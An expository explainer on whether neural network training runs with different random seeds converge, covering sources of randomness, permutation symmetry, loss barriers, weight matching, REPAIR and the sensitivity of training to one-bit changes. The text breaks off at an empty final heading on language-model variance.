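# What neural network training runs from different random seeds converge to

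## What does a random seed change, and what could training runs converge to?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. To train the network, people choose a loss, a formula that measures how far its outputs are from the desired outputs on a set of examples. A computer then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, using a method called gradient descent. It calculates the direction in which a small change to the parameters would reduce the loss fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats. Going through every example before each step would be slow, so each step uses a small group of examples, called a batch. One pass through the whole dataset is called an epoch.

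Several steps in this procedure are random, and a random seed is the number that fixes their outcome. Computers generate random-looking numbers with a deterministic formula, and the seed is the formula's starting value. Everything else that determines a run (the network's architecture, the data, the optimizer and its settings) makes up the training recipe. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds end at different parameters, usually with almost the same loss, and sometimes with very different behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Whether they converged to the same thing therefore depends on whether one compares their parameters, loss or behavior.

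### What the seed controls

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the sources of randomness in training. The best known is initialization, the parameter values from which training starts, which are typically drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. Data order is the sequence in which training examples go into batches, and many recipes reshuffle it every epoch. Image recipes often add augmentation, which alters each picture at random, for instance by flipping it left to right. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. For language models, initialization and data order can be the only two sources. The seed sets both in *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection of fifty pretraining runs, while *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives each its own seed.

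Seeds are labels, and their numerical size has no meaning. Seed 2 is no closer to seed 1 than seed 900 is. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) says there is "no intuitive explanation" of why one seed would work better than another.

A training run can use one seed for all its random choices or a separate seed for each. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) uses separate seeds for initialization, data order and augmentation, so changing only the data-order seed gives the network the same augmented images in a different order. When all three seeds were fixed, every run produced the same network.

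So "we used three seeds" can mean different things, and sometimes the seed controls less than the experimenters intended. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, the seed controlled the initial weights and the dropout but not the data shuffling, so all three runs went through the training set in the same order. The paper treats the resulting spread as a lower bound on the full variation between seeds, which is plausible, but nobody had yet checked by varying the data order as well.

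The seed does not control all the randomness in training. Software libraries for graphics processors often give up exact repeatability for speed. Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one such operation. A programmer can switch the effect off, which reduces speed by roughly 15%, but cannot control it with a seed. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) states that a fixed seed gives reproducible results only if the rest of the computing environment is the same. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs with all other randomness removed gave identical predictions on an ordinary processor but different ones on a graphics processor.

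### Same function, different parameters

Networks with different parameters can compute the same function. The smallest example multiplies its input by a parameter a and then by a parameter b, which gives f(x) = a·b·x. The output is 2x whether (a, b) is (1, 2), (2, 1) or (−1, −2), so these three networks cannot be told apart by their inputs and outputs.

Gradient descent can reach all three. Suppose there is one training example, which asks for the output 2 at the input 1, so that the loss is (ab − 2)². Every point on the curve ab = 2 then has zero loss. The slopes of the loss are 2b(ab − 2) for a and 2a(ab − 2) for b, and with very small steps they change a² and b² by equal amounts. The difference a² − b² therefore stays fixed throughout training, and the starting point decides where on the curve a run stops:

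| Start | End | Function at the start | Function at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, √3) | (1, 2) | f(x) = 0 | f(x) = 2x |
| (√3, 0) | (2, 1) | f(x) = 0 | f(x) = 2x |
| (0, −√3) | (−1, −2) | f(x) = 0 | f(x) = 2x |

Anyone who looked only at the parameters would report three different outcomes. Anyone who looked only at the function would report one.

The opposite mistake is to assume that two functions are identical because they match on the training data. For example, f(x) = x and g(x) = x² are equal at 0 and 1, so they have the same loss if those are the only training inputs. But at x = 3, f gives 3 and g gives 9.

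How much this matters depends on where later inputs come from. Inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. If the source produces only 0 and 1, the two functions agree on every in-distribution input, so no test set from that source would reveal the difference, however large it was. If the source spreads its inputs evenly between 0 and 1, the functions differ on new inputs, but by at most 0.25 (at x = 0.5). A test set from either source would not include x = 3, where they differ by 6.

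The solutions x and x² fit the training data equally well. The training procedure might favor one of them, which is called implicit bias, or the details and order of what happened in a particular run might determine the outcome, which is called path dependence.

### Converging to what?

Training is convergent if runs that start in many places finish in few. This fits well with the definition of an optimizing system in Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization*, which Flint meant to cover trees and house-builders as much as computer programs. An optimizing system tends to move toward a small set of configurations, the target set, from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley fits this definition, but moving billiard balls don't, because nudging one of them changes the arrangement in which they come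 to rest.

(Work on trained networks also uses the word "basin" by itself, for a region of low loss. That is a different idea from Flint's set of starting points.)

In training, the initialization sets the starting configuration and the data order perturbs the run at every step, so changing the seed tests the kind of robustness Flint describes. But we can't judge the result until we specify the target set.

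Flint's first example shows that whether a program converges can depend on how the target is defined. The program computes the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², starting from 1.0. If someone overwrites the running estimate partway through, the next steps pull it back toward √2. But if the program starts at −1, it ends at −√2, where the objective is also zero, and if it starts at exactly 0, it stops at once because the slope there is zero. So Flint isn't quite right to describe the target as the single number √2 and the basin of attraction as every number the computer can represent. If the target is "x equals √2", convergence fails for every negative start, while the same program converges from nearly every moderate starting value if the target is "x² equals 2".

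A commenter on the essay made a similar point about satellites, which Flint had offered as systems with no target because a nudged satellite does not return to its old orbit. The commenter replied that drag eventually brings satellites down, so a satellite is an optimizing system if its target is "a pile of junk on the Earth's surface". At the absurd extreme, as the wiki page *Defining optimization* notes, one could declare the exact outcome of any trajectory to be what the system was "optimizing" for. In that sense, a single training run converges to wherever it stopped.

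It is therefore useful to define a convergence target as the set of outcomes that runs of one recipe reliably reach, described at a stated level. Six levels are worth distinguishing.

| Level | Two runs agree when | A measure of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exact parameters | every parameter has the same value | distance between the two lists of parameters |
| Parameters up to symmetry | a change that leaves the function alone, such as renumbering the units, turns one network into the other | distance left over after the best such change |
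| Internal features | the same inputs produce similar patterns inside both networks | comparison of which inputs have similar patterns in each |
| In-distribution function | outputs match on new inputs from the training source | disagreement rate: the share of inputs with different answers |
| Out-of-distribution function | outputs match on inputs from another source | disagreement rate on those inputs |
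| Loss | the average error is the same | spread of the loss between runs |

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) distinguishes representational similarity, which concerns a network's inner activations, from functional similarity, which concerns its outputs. This distinction is the main division in this table.

Agreement at some levels of the table implies agreement at all the lower ones, but this does not hold for every level. Equal parameters guarantee agreement at every other level, and equal in-distribution outputs guarantee equal loss on those inputs. Equal loss does not guarantee equal outputs, since a network whose answers are always 1 too high has the same squared error as one whose answers are always 1 too low. Agreement on out-of-distribution inputs implies nothing about agreement on in-distribution ones, because they are different inputs, and internal features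 do not fit into this order at all.

The a·b·x network shows that two training runs can learn the same function without sharing internal features, and vice versa. Its only internal feature is the intermediate value a·x. Setting (a, b) to (1, 2) or (2, 1) gives the same function, 2x, but the intermediate value is x in the first case and 2x in the second. If (a, b) is (1, 3) instead, the intermediate value is x, as it is for (1, 2), but the function is 3x.

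Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove the general version for two-layer linear networks, which are the same construction with matrices W₁ and W₂ in place of a and b. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse changes the internal patterns but not the function, so the same function allows almost any internal patterns. On a task that places items in a hierarchy, they picked an optimal solution whose internal patterns draw the outline of an elephant, and the similarities between those patterns did not reflect the hierarchy.

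Braun and colleagues show, however, that among the solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights, the data alone determine how similar the network's internal representations of any two inputs are. In the toy case, the smallest value of a² + b² on the curve ab = 2 occurs at (√2, √2) and (−√2, −√2). These two networks have intermediate values with opposite signs, but the product of the intermediate values for two inputs x and x′ is 2xx′ in both. They also found that networks must use such task-specific patterns of similarity to be robust to noise in their parameters, but not to be robust to noise in their inputs. So whether networks trained from different seeds agree internally depends on which of the equally good solutions training finds, and we can't tell which from the test score.

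*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) derives functional similarity from representational similarity, which seems to contradict half of this, but the disagreement is mostly about definitions. In that paper, two representations count as similar when they preserve the input equally well, and functional similarity concerns what the representations preserve about a task. The networks (1, 2) and (1, 3) count as similar under these definitions because their intermediate values are identical and would serve any later computation equally well. They still give different answers because their last layers do different things with the same value. When comparing whole training runs, the networks' answers are what matter.

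### What would count as evidence

Flint's definition requires a small target set, but there is no agreed way to measure its size. One commenter on the essay complained that it gives no criteria for comparing the size of the target set with that of the basin of attraction. Another observed that anyone can pad a system's description with dummy dimensions that the dynamics always reset to zero. The basin then grows without limit while the target stays the same size, so a trivial system starts to look like an immensely powerful optimizer. The same problem arises with neural networks, where the target ab = 2 is a curve in a plane, with zero area and infinite length. Whether it counts as small depends on which of these we measure.

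The post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews several proposals for measuring optimisation but leaves the question open. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal takes the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved and counts how many times 1 must be halved to reach it, so the second-best outcome of eight scores 2 bits. If there are infinitely many outcomes, the measure needs a probability distribution over what would have happened by default instead of a count. A commenter argued that finding the right default distribution is basically the whole problem.

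Seed experiments can avoid part of this difficulty because a training recipe already has a default distribution, the one it uses to draw initial parameters. Researchers can test whether trained networks are more alike than untrained ones without knowing the absolute size of the target set. To claim convergence at some level, they then need a distance measure suited to that level, runs from several seeds, and a baseline.

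To isolate the effect of one source of randomness, Summers and Dinneen hold every other source constant, train 100 networks that differ only in that source, and compare the networks in pairs. They measure the disagreement rate, how strongly the outputs correlate, how similar the internal patterns are, and how much accuracy improves when two networks' predictions are averaged. Averaging would change nothing if the networks were redundant. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends randomizing as many sources as possible, which is better for estimating how well a recipe performs in general but can't show which source caused a difference.

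Leaving out the baseline of untrained models can reverse the reading of a result. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measure the distance between two language models by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the models assign identical probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) and grows as the probabilities move apart. They find an initial "uniform phase" in training. Models that all spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary agree closely even though they have learned nothing, so low divergence between trained models means little unless it is compared with the divergence between untrained ones.

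The baseline for disagreement between two classifiers also has to account for their accuracy. If each is right on 90% of inputs, they can disagree on at most 20%, and they reach that rate only if they never make a mistake on the same input. The same 20% would look like strong convergence if it were compared with the 90% disagreement expected from two classifiers that guess at random among ten classes.

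Two runs give only one distance, so they can't show how distances vary. More runs help, but rare outcomes are still easy to miss. If one run in ten ends up somewhere quite different from the rest, a set of five seeds has a 59% chance of including no such run. With ten seeds, the number *PolyPythias* has per model size, the chance is 35%.

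## Do runs from different seeds reach the same parameters once symmetries are removed?

Part of the difference between two runs' parameters is only in how the networks' units are ordered. Most networks pass their input through hidden layers made of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and sends the result on through its outgoing weights. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function exactly the same. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of n units has n! equivalent orderings (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n), or 3,628,800 for ten units. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ orderings for ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network.

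Training does not favor any particular ordering of the units in a layer. Researchers typically draw the starting weights of all units in a layer from the same distribution, so every ordering of a given starting point is equally likely. If gradient descent starts from a renumbered copy and uses the same batches, it ends at a renumbered copy of the original endpoint. So even if every seed led to the same ten units, two runs would have only a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of numbering them identically. Comparing raw parameters is therefore pointless, and the useful test is whether renumbering one network's units can bring its parameters close to the other's.

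### The loss barrier

Numbering the hidden units differently can ruin the average of two networks that compute the same function. Let relu(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so that relu(x) − relu(−x) = x for every x. A network with two hidden units computes this function if its first unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and its second has incoming and outgoing weights of −1. Swapping the units reverses the sign of every weight but leaves the function unchanged. If we average the two networks weight by weight, every weight is 0, and so is the output for every input.

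Along the straight line between the two networks, the function shrinks from x to zero at the midpoint, then grows back to x. A fraction λ of the way along, it is (1 − 2λ)²x.

The loss barrier measures this effect. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define it for two lists of parameters θ₁ and θ₂ as

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over λ from 0 to 1 of { L((1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) − [(1 − λ)L(θ₁) + λL(θ₂)] },

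where L is the loss. The part in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed evenly from one end to the other. In the two-unit example, with squared error on the inputs 1 and −1, both ends have zero loss and the midpoint has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected, and a region of low loss whose members all have this relation to each other is a basin.

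Units that use relu also have a scaling symmetry. Because relu(cz) = c·relu(z) for any positive c, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the network's output. Differences in scaling between two networks can also raise the loss of their average. Entezari and colleagues set this symmetry aside because gradient descent tends to reach solutions whose incoming and outgoing weights are balanced, though it has no similar tendency to favor one ordering of the units. In the a·b·x network, for example, a² − b² stays fixed during training, so weights that start small and grow end at nearly equal sizes.

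### Curved paths and the single-basin conjecture

In 2018 two groups showed that independently trained networks can be connected by a path of low loss even when the loss is high on the straight line between them. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018), trained pairs of image classifiers from different random initializations. For VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, test error rose to 90% in the middle of the straight line, which is no better than guessing. They then joined the two networks by a path with one movable bend and trained the position of the bend. At each step, they picked a random point on the path and shifted the bend to lower the loss there. Training loss and test error were nearly constant along the finished path. Draxler and colleagues, in *Essentially No Barriers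 in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018), independently found such curves using a method from quantum chemistry.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) still describes trained networks as points in extensive connected regions of low loss. But reaching the same connected region is a very weak form of convergence, because networks within it can make different predictions. Garipov and colleagues found that combining the predictions of a network at one end of the low-loss curve with those of a network 40% of the way along it improved accuracy as much as combining the predictions of the networks at the two ends. Combining identical predictions would not improve accuracy, so networks along the curve must compute different functions.

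Some minima can be connected by a curve only after the hidden units of one network are renumbered. The solutions of ab = 2 form two separate branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative, and any path between them must pass through a network whose output is zero. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) studies the matrix version of this problem. In linear networks with invertible weight matrices and at least two hidden units, swapping two units moves a solution from one branch to the other, so a curve can connect any two minima once the units of one are permuted if necessary. The branches of ab = 2 stay separate because that network has only one hidden unit.

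Entezari and colleagues conjectured that in networks with enough units per layer, the units in most solutions found by gradient descent can be renumbered so that no barrier remains on the straight line between any two of those solutions. If this is true, training finds essentially one basin, repeated in a huge number of copies that differ only in how their units are numbered.

Their own evidence was indirect. They proved the claim only for a network with one hidden layer, before any training. Trained networks had too many permutations to search, so they took one trained network, shuffled its units at random, and compared the barriers between these copies with the barriers between real runs. The barriers were similar across more than 3,000 trained networks. This fits the conjecture but is weak support for it in deep networks. VGG-16 and ResNet18 had barriers between 0.84 and 0.99 on every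 dataset in the comparison, even MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits. When the midpoint is about as bad as guessing, you can't tell from the barrier's height whether the two ends are shuffled copies or unrelated solutions.

### Finding the renumbering

What the conjecture needed was a way to find good permutations, and Ainsworth and colleagues offered three. The most practical is weight matching, which reorders network B to make its weights as similar as possible to those of network A:

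1. Leave A alone and start with B's units in their existing order.
2. Pick a hidden layer. For each pair of a unit in A and a unit in B, multiply their incoming weights one by one and add up the products. Do the same with their outgoing weights. The sum of both is the pair's score, which is high if the two units have similar connections.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. Fast exact algorithms exist for this step.
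4. Reorder B's units in that layer to match, then move to another layer. The scores there may have changed, because its neighbor has a new order.
5. Stop when no layer changes any more.

In the relu example, matching A's first unit with B's first unit gives a score of 1·(−1) + 1·(−1) = −2, and matching it with B's second unit gives 1·1 + 1·1 = 2. The total over both pairs is −4 in the existing order and 4 with B's units swapped. The algorithm therefore swaps them, which makes the two networks identical.

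Weight matching always stops, but it may not find the best permutation. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best permutations for several hidden layers at once is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. Weight matching runs in seconds to minutes and uses no data. Their most compute-intensive method, which learns the permutation from the training data, gave somewhat lower barriers.

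The two networks in each pair were trained from scratch, with different initializations and data orders. On MNIST, the barrier fell to zero. It also fell to zero on CIFAR-10 for sufficiently wide ResNets, the first such result for ResNets. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, it fell by 67%. Barriers also remained between narrow networks and between networks early in training.

The failures are hard to interpret, because not finding a permutation doesn't show that none exists. Ainsworth and colleagues mention that Benzing and colleagues, in the same year, connected networks at initialization using a permutation found at the end of training. At least some of the early failures may therefore have occurred because the search missed a permutation that exists. For the same reason, the conjecture is almost impossible to refute for a network of realistic width. However, Ainsworth and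 colleagues constructed solutions without gradient descent that no permutation connects. So where linear connectivity exists, it depends on which solutions training reaches as well as on the architecture.

The barrier after renumbering does not always fall as networks get wider. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied relu networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate another network. In their setting, the barrier falls, rises and then falls again as width increases (double descent).

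### Matched units are not identical units

The result for ResNets seemed to contradict earlier work, where even a strong alignment method left a barrier of 16 percentage points of error between two ResNet18s. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) traced the conflict to the type of normalization. Ainsworth and colleagues had used layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activity separately for each input, instead of the usual batch normalization, which applies a fixed scale to each unit after training. In ResNets eight times the standard width, the midpoint of two aligned networks reached 90.3% accuracy with layer normalization but only 32.3% with batch normalization.

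The scale matters because the matching is far from perfect. When Jordan and colleagues paired the units of two networks as well as they could, the responses of paired units typically had a correlation of only about 0.4. If X₁ and X₂ are the responses of two paired first-layer units with equal variance, the averaged unit has the variance

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) · Var(X₁) = 0.7 · Var(X₁).

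The averaged network loses 30% of the variation in its first layer, and this reduction tends to build up with depth. In merged VGG and ResNet50 networks, the variance in the last layers fell more than tenfold, and those layers responded almost identically to every image.

The paper's remedy, also named REPAIR, rescales and shifts each unit of the merged network so that its mean and standard deviation match their averages across the two original networks. In the example above, it multiplies the unit's standard deviation by 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, REPAIR raised midpoint accuracy from 66.0% to 94.1%, compared with 95.5% for the original networks. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, it raised midpoint accuracy from below 1% to 56.5%, about 20 points short of the original networks.

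How much this supports the conjecture is debatable. Jordan and colleagues count it as support but acknowledge that the rescaled network no longer lies on the straight line. Their correlation of 0.4 is also fairly direct evidence that, at least in the networks they tested, the numbering of units accounts for only part of the difference between two runs. Even under the best available pairing, paired units behave quite differently.

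*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the evidence for a single basin came from pairs of networks. For any two networks there may be a permutation that connects them, but a single basin requires one permutation per network that works for all the others at once. The paper offers only initial evidence for this stronger claim, showing that barriers among three networks fall as width increases. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) found a related weakness in the procedure that Ainsworth and colleagues use to merge many networks. The procedure aligns each network to the average of the others, but before alignment that average may perform badly and lie outside any basin.

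### Transformers have more symmetries

Renumbering does not remove all the symmetries of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes four nested classes of change that preserve a network's function. Permutations are the narrowest. Semi-permutations also allow splitting. For example, an attention head, one of the parallel parts that move information between positions in the input, can become two heads with 30% and 70% of its output. Orthogonal changes are rotations and reflections of the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. A common form of normalization depends only on the stream's length as a vector, so one can rotate the stream and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate. Invertible changes are the widest class. They apply inside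 a head, where only certain products of weight matrices affect the output, as in the two-layer linear networks of Braun and colleagues.

Theus and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers from scratch, using four seeds for the image models and training two GPT-2-style language models. Besides matching by weights or by the units' responses, they tried learned matching. This starts from weight matching, then uses gradient descent to adjust the permutations and the rotation so that networks near the middle of the line have low loss. The barriers, on test data, were:

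| Alignment | Image model, CIFAR-10 | Image model, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| By responses | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| By weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Each permitted change leaves network B's function exactly as it was, so the zeros describe the original networks, up to symmetry, even though finding the alignment used the training data. The learned permutations were also almost the same as those from weight matching, and the improvement came mainly from small corrections to the rotation.

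The evidence is weaker for language models. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a barrier of 0.41 means that the merged model gives the correct next token about a third less probability, on a geometric average, than the original models do. These models were also very small. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) claims only that linear connectivity typically fails for raw parameters and "often" emerges after accounting for symmetries.

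### Do all networks share a small set of weight directions?

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, make a different claim, that networks' parameters converge to a shared subspace "regardless of initialization, task, or domain". They collected more than 1,200 models and compared models of the same architecture layer by layer. After subtracting the average weights, they found that a few directions accounted for most of the remaining variation. They then rebuilt five unseen vision transformers using only 16 shared directions, and average accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8%.

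Most of this evidence can't support the part about initialization. The 500 Mistral-7B models in the collection are LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that adjust the same pretrained model, and the 50 LLaMA models are fine-tuned too. Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint start with their units in the same order, so their weights are already comparable. The 500 vision transformers came unfiltered from a public repository, where fine-tuned copies of a few pretrained models are common. The method doesn't reorder units to match them across models. Two transformers trained separately from scratch would have their hidden units in unrelated orders, so there would be little reason to expect shared directions in most layers, even if the networks had learned the same things.

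The experiments with models trained from scratch are more relevant. Nine ResNet-50s, each trained on a different dataset, kept an average accuracy of 77.9% when rebuilt from shared directions, compared with 81.0% originally. Kaushik and colleagues report similar success with image generators and 3D shape models. This is evidence of common structure, but that structure may come largely from the architecture. ResNet filters process small patches of an image, and the positions within a patch have the same order in every run. Filters that detect edges could therefore resemble each other across networks without any renumbering of units. A good control would shuffle the units of each network at random and repeat the analysis. If the shared directions survived, they would provide little evidence about whether the runs had reached matching units.

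Kaushik and colleagues state that their theory does not prove universality, and they leave experiments that isolate individual factors to future work. Even if the hypothesis is right, sharing a subspace is a much weaker condition than sharing a solution, because two models can use the same directions in very different amounts.

### Zero barrier, different functions

Two networks can compute the same function despite a high barrier between them, as in the relu example. They can also compute different functions with no barrier between them. For example, the model f(x) = w₁x + w₂x² computes x with weights (1, 0) and x² with weights (0, 1). These functions agree on the training inputs 0 and 1 but not elsewhere. Every weighted average of the two sets of weights also fits both training examples, so the barrier is exactly zero without any renumbering.

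The barrier is computed from an average loss on a particular set of inputs, so it misses differences in which inputs the networks get wrong and in how they behave on other inputs. People who merge networks rely on these differences. In slides on their conjecture, Entezari and colleagues say that solutions should be functionally diverse and lie in one basin if their weights are to be averaged. One way to get solutions in the same basin is to let the runs share part of their training.

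Ainsworth and colleagues split CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in a hundred classes, into two sets with no images in common. One set had 80% of the examples from the first fifty classes and 20% of those from the rest, and the other had the reverse. They trained one network on each set and aligned the two by weight matching. Some of the networks on the line between them had a lower test loss across all the classes than either original. Jordan and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary ResNets and REPAIR, and reached a loss of 1.30, compared with 1.73 for the best merged network in the earlier work. Yet of the two networks they merged, one was more accurate on the first fifty classes and the other on the second fifty.

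## Which source of randomness makes runs differ: initialization, data order or rounding error?

Most of the independently trained networks in these alignment experiments differed in both initialization and data order, so either could have caused the barriers between them. Initialization is usually suspected, because it sets a run's starting parameters.

### One source at a time

Summers and Dinneen's protocol can test this suspicion about initialization because it varies one source of randomness and holds the rest constant. The seed S₁ sets the initialization, the seed S₂ sets the data order, and setting S₃ to 1 turns off rounding differences. To measure the effect of initialization, they set (S₁, S₂, S₃) to (1, 1, 1), (2, 1, 1) and so on up to (100, 1, 1). For data order, they increase S₂ instead.

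Rounding differences arise because a graphics processor adds numbers in whatever order its parallel parts finish and rounds each intermediate sum. This source of randomness has no seed, so researchers measure it by letting the order of addition vary and repeating an otherwise identical run 100 times.

In their main test, a 14-layer ResNet reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 500 epochs. The standard deviation in this table is the typical distance of a run's accuracy from the average.

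| What varies | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement rate | Gain from averaging two networks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% | 1.81 |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.83 |
| Rounding | 0.22 | 10.5% | 1.76 |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% | 1.82 |

The standard deviations are uncertain by up to 0.02, so these runs do not support ranking one source above another. Two networks that started from identical parameters disagreed on as many test images as two networks that shared only the training recipe. Similarly, pairs of runs of a small recurrent language model disagreed on 17.3% of next-token predictions when only the initialization varied, 17.3% when only dropout and similar random operations varied, and 17.4% when both did.

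If these four sources contributed independently, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) would add, giving a combined standard deviation of √(0.23² + 0.25² + 0.23² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.47 points. The observed figure is 0.26, so each source alone produces nearly as much variation as all four together.

### One bit is enough

To find out why, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that has the same effect. They changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the computer's number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. Everything else stayed the same, including the rounding. The accuracies of the original and altered networks differed by 0.18 points after one epoch, 2.33 points after two and 10.42 points after three.

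Both networks finished training with about 90% accuracy, but they differed. Over 100 runs, each with one bit changed in a different random weight, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points, and pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of images. Changing a single bit therefore caused almost as much variation between runs as replacing all the weights.

A toy calculation shows why this makes every source look equally large. Suppose the gap between two runs doubles at every step until it is as large as the gap between two unrelated runs, defined as 1. A gap that starts at 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ takes 31 steps to reach 1, and a gap that starts at 0.1 takes four. The ResNet trained for about 49,000 steps, so this 27-step difference no longer matters by the end. The doubling rate is invented, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. If the gap grew by only 1% per step, the gap from the one-bit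 change would still take only about 2,150 steps to reach 1, or less than 5% of training.

When training is this unstable, varying one source of randomness at a time shows only whether that source disturbs training, not how strong its effect is.

If this explanation is right, the sources of randomness should have effects of different sizes when training is stable. Summers and Dinneen found this in linear models, which have no hidden layers. The loss of a linear model has a single valley, so small differences between runs cannot grow. A one-bit change never altered a test prediction. Varying only the initialization led to 0.5% disagreement and varying everything led to 5.5%, so most of the disagreement came from sources other than initialization.

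In some networks, a one-bit change has only about half the effect of varying everything. With one convolutional hidden layer, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the image, the one-bit change caused 6.4% disagreement, compared with 12.7% when everything varied. For a small network on MNIST, the figures were 0.30% and 0.56%. But in the deeper networks that Summers and Dinneen tried on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the one-bit change came close to the full effect. Switching to another optimizer, changing the momentum or limiting the size of the gradients did not make training more stable.

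### Why other studies ranked the sources differently

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* recounts several other studies that did find a difference between the effects of initialization and data order. *Deep Ensembles* (2019), by Fort and colleagues, found that data order changed predictions less than initialization did when the learning rate (the size of the training steps) was below its best value. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* found that runs agreed more when they shared an initialization, but not when they shared a data order. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* reported that data order had a larger effect than initialization.

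*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* also repeated Summers and Dinneen's experiment. It confirmed that the variation comes from extreme sensitivity to starting conditions rather than from any particular source of randomness, but found that the result depends on how long training lasts.

From the toy calculation, we would expect the answer to depend somewhat on the length of the run. If a run is too short for a small disturbance to grow to its full size, larger disturbances will still have larger effects. A new initialization changes every weight at once, so it would have a larger effect than the other sources in short runs and in runs with small steps. In stable training, data order could matter more, because early differences fade while each new batch adds another disturbance. That would fit both the linear models and the studies that found data order more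 important. This is a conjecture, and one result seems to count against it. Summers and Dinneen cut their maximum learning rate to a quarter and still found 11.7% disagreement from initialization and 11.6% from data order. But their runs with the lower rate lasted at least 500 epochs, which may have been long enough for any early advantage to disappear.

### When does the outcome become settled?

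Comparing finished networks can't show when they parted ways. Frankle and colleagues, in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), addressed this with a branching experiment:

1. Initialize a network and train it for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, each with a different data order.
4. Measure the loss barrier, or the matching rise in error, on the straight line between the two results.
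5. Repeat with other values of k.

If k is 0, the copies share only their initialization, so a high barrier means that data order alone can send two runs into different basins. The smallest k at which the barrier disappears is the point after which data order no longer changes the basin. The copies' units start in the same order, so there is no need to renumber them before the test.

Frankle and colleagues found that standard image classifiers pass this point early in training. For those networks, the initialization and a fairly short stretch of training together determine the basin, rather than the initialization alone.

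Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied much smaller disturbances. They found that in an initial "chaotic" phase, even an extremely small change to one of two otherwise identical runs reliably makes them diverge, and that this sensitivity falls rapidly as training continues. They measured the distance and the barrier between the resulting networks before and after matching up their units, in case some units had only swapped roles after the split.

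A related test by Summers and Dinneen seems to contradict this. They trained 100 networks identically for some number of epochs, then let the seeds differ. After 50 shared epochs out of 500, the standard deviation of accuracy was nearly as high as with no shared epochs, and it fell only gradually as they moved the split later. If the early phase were decisive, sharing it should have made the finished networks much more alike.

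Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Summers and Dinneen changed the randomness for the rest of training, so the runs received new disturbances at every step, while a one-time disturbance has to grow by itself. They also measured accuracy instead of barriers. Networks in the same basin can make different predictions, so two runs could be committed to one basin by epoch 50 and still end up with different errors. The early phase may therefore determine which basin a run reaches without determining which function it learns.

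### Splitting the variance in a language model

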